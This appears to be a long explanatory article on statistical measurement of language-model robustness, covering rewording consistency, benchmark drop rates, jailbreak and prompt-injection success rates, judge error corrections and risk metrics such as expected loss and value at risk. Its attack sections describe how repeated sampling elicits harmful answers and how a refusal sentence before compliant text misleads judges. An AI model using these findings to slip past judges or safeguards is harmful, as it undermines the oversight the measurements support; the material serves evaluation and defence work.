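### Subtracting the variation that was already there

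Suppose the chatbot answers "yes" to the customer's question 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. Two answers to the same question then disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If a rewording lowers the share of "yes" to 50%, an answer to the original disagrees with an answer to the rewording 50% of the time. An evaluator who asks each version once and reports a flip rate of 50% is mostly reporting noise, because the answers would disagree 32% of the time without any rewording.

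Subtracting the 32% leaves 18 points, but this correction can give a negative result. If a different rewording raises the share of "yes" to 95%, original and reworded answers disagree 23% of the time, and the subtraction gives −9 points. It is better to measure how often repeated answers to the same wording disagree, for each of the two wordings, and subtract the average. For yes-or-no answers, the result is the squared difference between the two shares of "yes", which is 0.3² = 0.09 for the first rewording and 0.15² = 0.0225 for the second. It is zero only if the rewording doesn't change the shares.

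Longer answers need a measure of similarity. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose the following test:

1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the perturbed one.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity of pairs of answers.
3. Compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and perturbed answers. The difference between these two distributions is the effect size.
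4. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups and recompute the difference. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one, counting the real one as an extra shuffle.

The test needs no correct answers and no access to the model's weights. But it can miss some changes because it doesn't compare the perturbed answers with each other. If the chatbot originally says "yes" half the time, an original answer disagrees with another answer half the time, whether that other answer is original or perturbed. The test would then barely detect a rewording that makes the chatbot always say "yes", at least if the similarity score only records whether two answers agree. Adding the missing comparison would fix this.

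How much the correction matters depends on the output being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas, while repeated sampling from the same model explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained only 4% and repeated sampling 34%. We would therefore learn very little about how prompts affect the number of ideas from a study that used one answer per prompt.

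*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the variation from sampling and from wording separately. It asks each question with 10 random seeds, then in 30 wordings with sampling randomness set to zero. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the paper treats the spread as undefined rather than zero, because otherwise a model that refused every question would look perfectly stable.

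Repeated runs also let evaluators estimate an error margin. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies choices such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It ran each accepted rewording four times, matched 262 prompts with their originals, and reported the change in behaviour with a 95% confidence interval. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable shift.

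### Consistency under rewording

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions and gave them to 13 models, with the sampling randomness removed. They graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and used several measures:

- the mismatch rate, the share of questions for which the grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade over all wordings
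- the share of questions with at least two different grades
- the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording
- the share that it gets right in at least one wording

On a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by only 2.3 points when the most common grade across all wordings of a question replaced the grade for its original wording. Yet the two grades differed on 21.8% of questions, and 39.8% of questions received at least two different grades across wordings. At least a quarter of the differences between the two grades must have been between a wrong answer and no attempt, because GPT-3.5 got fewer than 10% of the questions right under either measure. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, got 94.0% of a set of school maths problems right in their original wording and 89.7% on average over all wordings. Current models may be less sensitive to changes in wording.

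The last two measures depend on how many wordings of each question the evaluator tries. If a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, it will get all the wordings of a question right 74% of the time with six wordings and 36% of the time with twenty. Scores on these measures are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same number of wordings.

Faulty rewordings also inflate measured inconsistency. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the reworded questions asked exactly the same thing as the original. If 4% of rewordings change the question, and each question has five rewordings, then 18% of questions have at least one faulty rewording. Faghih and colleagues repeated the check with stricter judges and reached the same conclusions, so faulty rewordings are probably not the main cause of their results.

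Other developers reduce consistency to one number. *RoParQ* (2025) takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across paraphrases of each question, averages it over the questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average. The score rises by one each time the average halves, so an average of 0.25 gives a score of 2, an average of 0.125 gives 3, and a perfectly consistent model, with an average of 0, has an infinite score.

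The performance drop rate is older and simpler:

PDR = (original score − perturbed score) / original score

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% gives a PDR of 25%. The reverse change, from 60% to 80%, gives −33%, and *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises this asymmetry. PDR also doesn't account for guessing. On questions with four options, a model that falls from 50% to 25% has lost all of its advantage over random guessing, but its PDR is only 50%.

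*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured drops in accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the drop in percentage points under the worst perturbation of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typing errors, spacing and other word-level edits | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
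| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Larger and generally more capable models were much more robust to stray characters but hardly more robust to typing errors. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average drop under three word-level perturbations only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The small effect of paraphrases is harder to interpret because GPT-4o wrote them and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

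They also split the variance in correctness into a part due to the question and a part due to the perturbation. If a model gets one question right in all four versions and another in two of the four, the variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125 from differences between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the share of the variance due to the perturbation, which is two thirds in this example. The score was roughly 50% for most open-weight models and above 25% for the commercial ones.

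This share is a poor basis for choosing a model. A model that answers each question correctly in 99% of its versions has a brittleness score of 100%, because its errors all depend on the wording, while a model that always fails the same half of the questions scores 0%. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so they treat the part attributed to perturbation as an upper bound, because it includes sampling noise.

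A single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A rank correlation is more informative, because that percentage counts even one swap between two nearly equal models as a change. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of models' writing, reports both the rank correlation between two wordings of a prompt and the average change in score, because all scores can shift together without changing the order. The shifts can be large, as when Mistral Large 4's average rose from 5.16 with the original prompt to 7.97 with one of five rewordings.

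### A robustness score that points both ways

Before using a ready-made score, it helps to check whether a high value means the model is robust or sensitive. IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) perturbs prompts with paraphrases, typing errors and changes of punctuation or capitals. The score is the number of perturbations that cause a different response, divided by the total number. By that formula, a model whose answer changes every time scores 1, but the same page describes a model with a score close to 1 as robust and one close to 0 as sensitive.

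IBM does not appear to have corrected this. Another copy of IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* has the same formula, while IBM's *Metrics computation with the Python SDK* describes a higher score as more stable and gives no formula. Most likely, the formula should be 1 minus the share of changed answers. LatticeFlow, which offers a similar test, defines its score as the share of perturbed answers that keep their meaning. Users can check IBM's formula by running the metric on a model that always returns the same answer.

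IBM's metric also samples only five records by default, so a model that is unstable on 45% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing all five.

### Attack success rate

The two main types of attack on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something it should refuse. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as an email it has to summarise. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted.

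*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack's success rate is usually the share of *goals* the attacker reaches, and that evaluators differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. One published comparison gave a new jailbreak method a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. The new method counted as successful on a goal if at least one of 392 answers was harmful, while the established one had a single answer per goal. With 392 answers, even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

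Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well repetition works without a jailbreak. They sent each plain harmful request to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with sampling randomness set high, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack clearly has to beat plain repetition to show that it adds anything.

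The list of goals matters too. That earlier study counted it as harmful when a model answered questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the study's ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

Developers report much better results for recent models, mostly on their own tests. OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate results for fixed jailbreak prompts, conversations over several turns, and prompt injection. A model's configuration also affects its results. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its public website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.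 A success rate measured on the bare model can therefore differ from the rate that customers or attackers experience.

### From one attempt to a thousand

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of causing a breach (p = 0.1%), the chance of at least one breach in K = 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

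Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose 10% of a company's tasks have a weakness that an attack exploits 1% of the time, and the other 90% have none. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts on each task the attacker has broken only the weak 10%. When targets differ like this, the formula overstates how many of them the attacker will break.

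Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lets readers check this, because it gives success rates per attempt and over repeated attempts. All the attacks are prompt injections against agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The fourth column applies the formula to the rate per attempt.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
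|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 68% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mixed tasks | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

In the computer-use test, all 15 or so successes came from a single scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. Neither 0.54% nor 66% describes this well, so it makes sense to report both the success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

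The formula can also be too optimistic, because an attacker who learns from each refusal, like the fraudster who studies the loan scorer's answers, has a better chance on later attempts. However, Anthropic notes that many attempts against a real system raise the risk of detection.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replace the single p with a separate probability for each prompt, and use extreme value theory to forecast the worst ones:

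1. For each test prompt, measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It may be tiny even if the model refuses every time in an ordinary test.
2. Convert each p into the score −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
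4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst in 10,000 and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000. The chance of at least one failure is then one minus the product of each prompt's chance of not failing, which allows some prompts to be more dangerous than others.

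Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using up to 1,000 prompts to fit the forecasts and up to 90,000 to check them. Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a rare behaviour will probably appear after release, but not to certify that it won't.

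The fit depends on only ten prompts, and it assumes that users will send the same kind of prompts as the evaluator did, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which a developer can compute directly. To measure harmful answers in general, the evaluator has to sample many answers and judge each one.

### When the judge makes mistakes

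A judge has a sensitivity, the share of real successes that it recognises, and a false positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The reported rate is

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, and the true attack success rate is 1%, the measured rate is 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the measured successes are false positives. If a safer model has a true rate of 0.1%, the measured rate with the same judge is about 2.1%, so a tenfold difference in true success rates appears as 2.9% against 2.1%.

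Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model judges:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This would recover the 1% exactly if the judge's error rates were known exactly, but the evaluator has to estimate them from answers that people have labelled. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10 of 500 harmless answers. The 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%, so the corrected success rate could be anything from 0 to 2.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the labelled answers and the test itself. When attacks rarely succeed, most of the labelling effort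 should go into failed attacks.

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge assesses 80% of each system's answers correctly. But its errors lean in different directions for the two systems, so it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected comparisons can even have the wrong sign.

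Real judges can be far worse than the one in the calculation. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models raised fewer false alarms, and 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. For a judge with a sensitivity of 6%, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by at most 0.06, which multiplies any error in the reported rate by at least 16.

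The chat-model judges were also easy to mislead. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful text reversed their verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, and a refusal sentence at the start was often enough to do this. An attack may seem to fail only because the answer opens with a refusal before it complies. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that judges' resistance to manipulation varies greatly with the judge model and its instructions.

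IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) searches a model's answers for a list of refusal phrases. It describes the result as a lower bound on robustness, because a model can deflect an attack without using any of those phrases. But an answer that contains a refusal phrase and then complies would also count as robust, so the score can be too high and is not a reliable lower bound.

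False positives inflate the measured success rate more when the evaluator repeats an attack until the judge reports a success. If the judge has a false positive rate of 2% and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to reach 87% of its goals within 100 attempts at each. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that tries many variations looked like the best of those tested, but had the lowest success rate after a correction for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several apparent successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

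Its correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. The correction works only if the precision comes from the same test. The judge in the calculation has a precision of 31% when 1% of attacks succeed, but 98% on a labelled set that is half harmful. Multiplying by 98% would lower the reported success rate only from 2.9% to 2.8%.

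*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models vote on every attack that appeared to succeed. Both models resisted most attacks. The vote removes false positives, but nobody re-examined the attacks that appeared to fail, so the count omits any harmful answers that the original judge missed.

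### Agents that read untrusted content

Agents are often easier to judge, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. But such a check doesn't always settle whether an attack succeeded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections, a model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful and a rule-based check 15.4%.

An agent that ignores everything it reads is immune to prompt injection but useless, so *INFUSE* also measures how well agents complete their real task, with and without an attack. A weak agent may also look robust because it can't carry out the attacker's instruction. This might explain why, according to the model judge, attacks succeeded only 8.4% of the time against the small GPT-5-Nano, compared with 26.3% against GPT-5, though the benchmark's results don't establish the cause. The rate for the later GPT-5.4 was 12.6%.

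The largest body of evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The competition's 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A follow-up benchmark, which Anthropic helped to build, uses 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. An attacker who gets 15 attempts has a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have safeguards of their own, so this difference doesn't favour Claude.

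Results for one kind of task don't carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, while attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted injections typed directly into the chat better than those arriving through tools and outside content. Only the result for tools and outside content is relevant to an agent that reads email.

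Safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. In Anthropic's browser test, which made 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and never with the strongest ones. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Without safeguards, only 0.9% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting a decline in Mythos 5's resistance to prompt injection beneath a reassuring headline.

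The biggest doubt about such tests, as with image classifiers, is whether the attacks were strong enough. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks give a false sense of security, and its coding test uses an automated attacker that learns from experience. But that attacker learned on earlier models, then applied the same knowledge to Claude Opus 5. This mismatch may explain part of the fall in its success rate, from 7.0% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself would give a better measurement, and probably a higher rate.

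## Turning a robustness score into a risk metric

An attack success rate of 0.56% or an RGR of 0.76 describes a model, but risk also depends on how often the model encounters an attack or an error and how much harm a failure does. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as Tamponi and colleagues note. Two lenders can use the same credit scorer and face very different risks if one lends €1,000 at a time and the other lends €200,000.

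To turn a robustness score into a risk metric, the evaluator chooses the scenarios that matter, assigns a loss to each and sets a threshold. The evaluator then states the error margin, makes a decision, and measures again when something changes.

### From a score to an expected loss

The expected yearly loss from a scenario is the number of events per year, times the probability that an event makes the model fail, times the loss per failure. The table shows made-up figures for a lender.

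| Scenario | Events per year | Model fails | Loss per failure | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 1,000 | 0.4% | €5,000 | €20,000 |
| Fraudulent applications | 200 | 10% | €8,000 | €160,000 |
| Recession | 0.1 | 30% | €4 million | €120,000 |

Only the "Model fails" column comes from robustness tests, and each row needs a different test: random sampling, an attack and a stress test. Halving the failure rate under typing errors saves €10,000 a year, while halving it under fraud saves €80,000. A lender who tests only for robustness to random noise therefore measures the smallest of the three risks.

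How often each kind of request occurs can reverse a comparison based on refusal rates. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests that a chatbot answers by how common such requests are in real use. In its figures, a model refuses 84.8% of requests for sexual content and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. But requests for sexual content make up 5.9% of real use, and those about violence and extremism 0.8%, so the ones the model answers are 0.9% and 0.15% of all requests. (The paper prints these two results roughly the other way round, which doesn't fit its formula.) Severity gets even less attention. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks in the survey distinguish levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

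*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) applies the same idea to a car's emergency braking system. It adds up the failure probabilities under glare, a scratched lens and an ageing sensor, each weighted by how often the car encounters that condition. The total has to stay below 10^−9 per hour, aviation's limit for its most critical functions, and each condition gets a share of that limit.

No test of this kind can confirm such a low limit. Levy and Perl calculate their error margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2 × 10^18 images for a margin of 10^−9 at 99% confidence. Their tool, RoMA, estimates failure probabilities by fitting a normal distribution to the model's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. In a check on text with typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44%, and the exact value was 94.61%. The estimate is close, but its error is more than a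 million times the limit. Comparing a limit per hour with a failure rate per image also requires knowing how many images the system processes in an hour and how many it has to get wrong before the car fails to brake.

Some companies calculate risk by multiplying ratings instead of probabilities and losses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 as likelihood × severity × observability. The review gave the company 0% on whether its method was precisely defined, because it was unclear where the component ratings came from.

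### The cost of a bad year

An expected loss averages good years with disastrous ones, whereas value at risk (VaR), a measure from finance, focuses on the bad years. The 95% VaR is the smallest loss that a company exceeds in at most 5% of years. If a lender simulates 100 years of losses from model failures, its estimate of the 95% VaR is the sixth-largest annual loss, because at most five years exceed it.

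| Number of years | Loss in each |
|---|---|
| 60 | none |
| 25 | €10,000 |
| 9 | €50,000 |
| 4 | €200,000 |
| 2 | €1 million |

The average annual loss is €35,000. When the years are ranked from lowest loss to highest, the 95th has a loss of €200,000, which is the 95% value at risk (VaR). VaR doesn't measure how large the losses are in the five worst years. Their average, the conditional value at risk, is €520,000.

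Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, calculates such a figure for an attack that poisons the data of a ranking system. The calculation uses FAIR, a risk model from information security, with a lowest, most likely and highest value for each input:

- attacks per year: 1, 5 and 10
- the attackers' capability: 20%, 50% and 80%
- the system's resistance: 10%, 20% and 30%
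- direct loss per successful attack: $1,000, $4,000 and $8,000
- chance of a fine or judgment: 60%, 80% and 100%
- size of the fine or judgment: $4,000, $8,000 and $14,000

A program then draws values from these ranges 1,000 times. The average yearly loss is $55,884, the 90th percentile is $87,879, and the AI value at risk "at the 95th confidence level" is $81,589.

Robustness enters the calculation as the system's resistance, and an attack succeeds when the attackers' capability exceeds that resistance. With these inputs, almost every attack succeeds, so robustness hardly affects the result. If the system's resistance were 40%, 50% and 60% instead, about half of the attacks would fail and the average loss would drop to about $28,000.

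Enríquez's method understates the 95% VaR. Enríquez considered the distribution unstable at both ends, cut off the lowest and highest 10% of the simulated years, and took the 95th percentile of the rest. That is only the 86th percentile of the full distribution, so losses exceed the stated figure in about 14 years out of 100 instead of 5. In the lender's example, the same cut lowers the VaR from €200,000 to €50,000. The instability is a problem, since 1,000 simulations leave only 50 in the worst 5%, but running 100,000 would solve it without discarding the high-loss years that VaR is meant to measure.

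A loss estimate also shows whether a defence is worth its price. In the journal version of the paper, the return on a defence is the net saving divided by the cost. In one of Enríquez's examples, a control costs €10,000 and removes 80% of a €100,000 exposure, so the return is (80,000 − 10,000) / 10,000 = 7, or 700%. The 80% figure could come from testing robustness before and after installing the defence.

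### Setting a threshold

An organisation should base the threshold on its risk appetite, the loss it is willing to accept. Suppose the lender accepts fraud losses of €100,000 a year. With 200 attempts a year and a loss of €8,000 per success, the attack success rate can be at most 100,000 / (200 × 8,000), or 6.25%. The scorer in the table exceeds this limit, with a rate of 10%.

Published thresholds are rarely derived this way. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades a chatbot "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between half and one and a half times that of a reference system. The grade compares a model with other models, so it would mean less if the reference system got worse. "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, which the developers chose because no current system reaches it.

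*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula for a robustness pass rate:

threshold = the higher of (floor) and (claimed rate − tolerated drop)

If a provider claims 92% and tolerates a drop of 5 points, and the floor for the sector is 85%, the threshold is 87%. A provider that claims only 80% still has to reach 85%. The formula shows how the threshold was chosen, so an auditor can check the threshold as well as the result. But a provider can lower its threshold as far as the floor by claiming less, so the strictness of the test depends mostly on whoever sets the floor.

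Babaei and Giudici, in *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence*, suggest taking the threshold from a statistical test. Because their R² score depends on squared differences, they propose the Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to compare two sets of forecast errors. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 1.96, and a higher value triggers an escalation. They give no worked example, but the test could go as follows:

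1. For each test case, take the squared error with the perturbed input and subtract the squared error with the original input.
2. Average these differences and divide by the standard error of the average.
3. Escalate if the result is above 1.96.

The first step requires the real outcomes. The R² score squares the changes in the output, and because squared changes can't cancel, a test of whether they average zero would flag almost any change.

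The larger problem is that this test can detect damage but can't show whether the damage matters. Suppose the squared error rises by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The test statistic is 1.3 with 400 cases, which is too low to trigger escalation, but 4.2 with 4,000 cases, which is high enough, even though the damage is the same. A provider could therefore avoid escalation by testing fewer cases. The remedy is to set the largest tolerable rise in advance and require evidence that the actual rise is smaller, which makes a test with few cases harder to pass.

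Babaei and Giudici also map their metrics onto an ISO/IEC standard for AI risk management. They equate the likelihood of a risk with 1 minus the score, and its severity with the number and kind of people affected. For their salary-growth model under a tail swap, this likelihood is 24% by RGR and 96% by the R² score. For an R² score of −2.6 it would be 360%, which is impossible for a probability. Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti, in *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, describe the scores as percentages of an ideal situation of full quality, and a score's distance from that ideal isn't the probability of a harmful event.

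### A compliance score and its error margin

A compliance score combines several properties in one number. The one that Sokolov and colleagues study uses RGA for accuracy, RGR for robustness and a third rank score, RGE, for explainability, which measures how much the predictions change when the evaluator removes features. Each gives a curve with L points, from mild to severe. The compliance score is

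V = (1/L³) × the sum of m(a_i, e_j, r_k) over all i, j and k

where a, e and r are points on the accuracy, explainability and robustness curves, and m is some kind of mean. The score leaves out fairness, which *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) aims to add to the same family of metrics. Until then, a model that discriminates can still score well.

Earlier work reported the score as a single value, although another test sample would have given a different one. Sokolov and colleagues estimate the error margin with a paired bootstrap:

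1. From the 300 test cases, draw 300 at random, allowing repeats.
2. Compute accuracy, explainability and robustness on that same draw, and combine them.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the combined scores.

"Paired" refers to the second step. Drawing separately for each metric would lose the correlation between their errors. In simulations with a known true score, the paired intervals contained that score 94% to 97% of the time, while intervals from separate draws contained it 80% to almost 100% of the time.

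The method's first application is to the German credit data, with 700 cases for training and 300 for testing. The robustness curve uses tail swaps. TOPSIS, in the last row, measures how close a model is to an ideal result and how far it is from the worst one.

| Way of combining | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.631 (0.603–0.661) | 0.672 (0.646–0.700) |
| Geometric mean | 0.535 (0.492–0.567) | 0.601 (0.567–0.632) |
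| Quadratic mean | 0.699 (0.678–0.725) | 0.721 (0.701–0.746) |
| TOPSIS | 0.380 (0.357–0.406) | 0.415 (0.394–0.438) |

The random forest scores higher than the logistic regression in every row. But the logistic regression's score ranges from 0.38 to 0.70 depending on the row, a spread several times the width of any interval in the table. A threshold of 0.6 is therefore meaningless until someone specifies how to combine the three metrics. Assuming that the metrics have independent errors made little difference here, narrowing one of the eight intervals by 1.3% and widening the others by up to 3.1%.

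### Two checks on one agent

Correlated errors matter more in the second application, a simulated AI agent that acts on someone's behalf, for example by making payments. One check decides beforehand whether the agent may act, and another verifies afterwards that the action matched the authorisation. Sokolov and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes, 492 of which had faults of sixteen kinds, and used 300 for testing. They modelled each check with a logistic regression and scored it by the geometric mean of its three metrics. The first check scored 0.937 (0.915 to 0.954) and the second 0.862 (0.828 to 0.897).

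The compliance score for the whole chain is the product, 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The decision rule compares this interval with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, the whole interval is above it, so the action goes ahead. If the threshold is 0.80, it falls inside the interval, so the system passes the decision to someone else. The chain would fail if the whole interval were below the threshold.

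Assuming that the two checks have independent errors gives an interval from 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% narrower. The published intervals are enough to see why. Sampling error in the first check moves the product by about 0.0086, and sampling error in the second by about 0.0165. If the two were independent, they would often partly cancel, and the typical error would be

√(0.0086² + 0.0165²) = 0.0186

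But both scores come from the same 300 episodes. A sample with many easy episodes raises both, and the correlation between them is 0.314. The typical error is then

√(0.0086² + 0.0165² + 2 × 0.314 × 0.0086 × 0.0165) = 0.0208

which is the larger figure by the reported margin. The practical effect is small, because the verdict changes only for thresholds between 0.768 and 0.773 or between 0.843 and 0.847. It is larger when the links have more in common. For a made-up chain of the two German credit models, the correlation is 0.712 and assuming independence narrows the interval by 23.6%.

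The choice of perturbation matters much more than this. On the German credit data, the correlation between the explainability and robustness curves is −0.14 with tail swaps and +0.54 with Gaussian noise for the logistic regression, and −0.31 and +0.47 for the random forest. When Sokolov and colleagues scored the agent's checks with full curves, replacing tail swaps with noise raised every score by 1.1 to 3.4 times the width of its interval. With noise, assuming independence also understated the uncertainty in every case, by 2.5% to 21.8%. The interval covers only random variation in the test sample, so a provider who switches to a milder perturbation can raise its score by more than the interval's full width.

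### Certificates, decisions and retests

Sokolov and colleagues therefore want each score to come with an uncertainty certificate, similar to a measuring instrument's calibration certificate. The certificate lists the model, the data, the perturbation, the component scores and their covariances, and the combined score with its interval. A signature makes later changes detectable. The certificate for the agent expires after 90 days.

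The 90 days are a convention, and a model can change the day after its test. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that a claim should hold only for one frozen configuration, including the prompts and tools, and should also lapse when monitoring raises an alarm.

Responding to an alarm also has a cost. If a lender withdraws its scorer, people have to do the work, and a report that counts only the scorer's failures will always make withdrawal look better. Suppose the scorer has started to get 8% of applications wrong, human reviewers get 1% wrong, and a wrong decision costs €2,000. Switching to reviewers avoids losses of 0.07 × €2,000 = €140 per application on average, so it is worthwhile only if the extra cost of a review is below €140.

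Repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad model will pass by chance. If it has a 2.5% chance of passing each test, 24 attempts give it a 46% chance of passing at least once. A regulator can respond by halving the permitted chance of a false pass with every retest. In a simulation by deVadoss with 24 rounds, this nearly eliminated false passes, but acceptable models passed only 21% of the time, compared with 94% when the standard stayed the same. A third scheme, α-investing, restores some of the allowance for error after each pass. It has a proven limit on the proportion of false passes, but in the simulation it produced more false passes than plain repetition and approved slightly fewer acceptable models.

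### Averages and minimum rules

An average lets high accuracy make up for low robustness. The table compares a model that scores 0.95 on both accuracy and explainability but 0.40 on robustness with one that scores 0.75 on everything.

| Way of combining | 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 | 0.75 on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic mean | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.75 |
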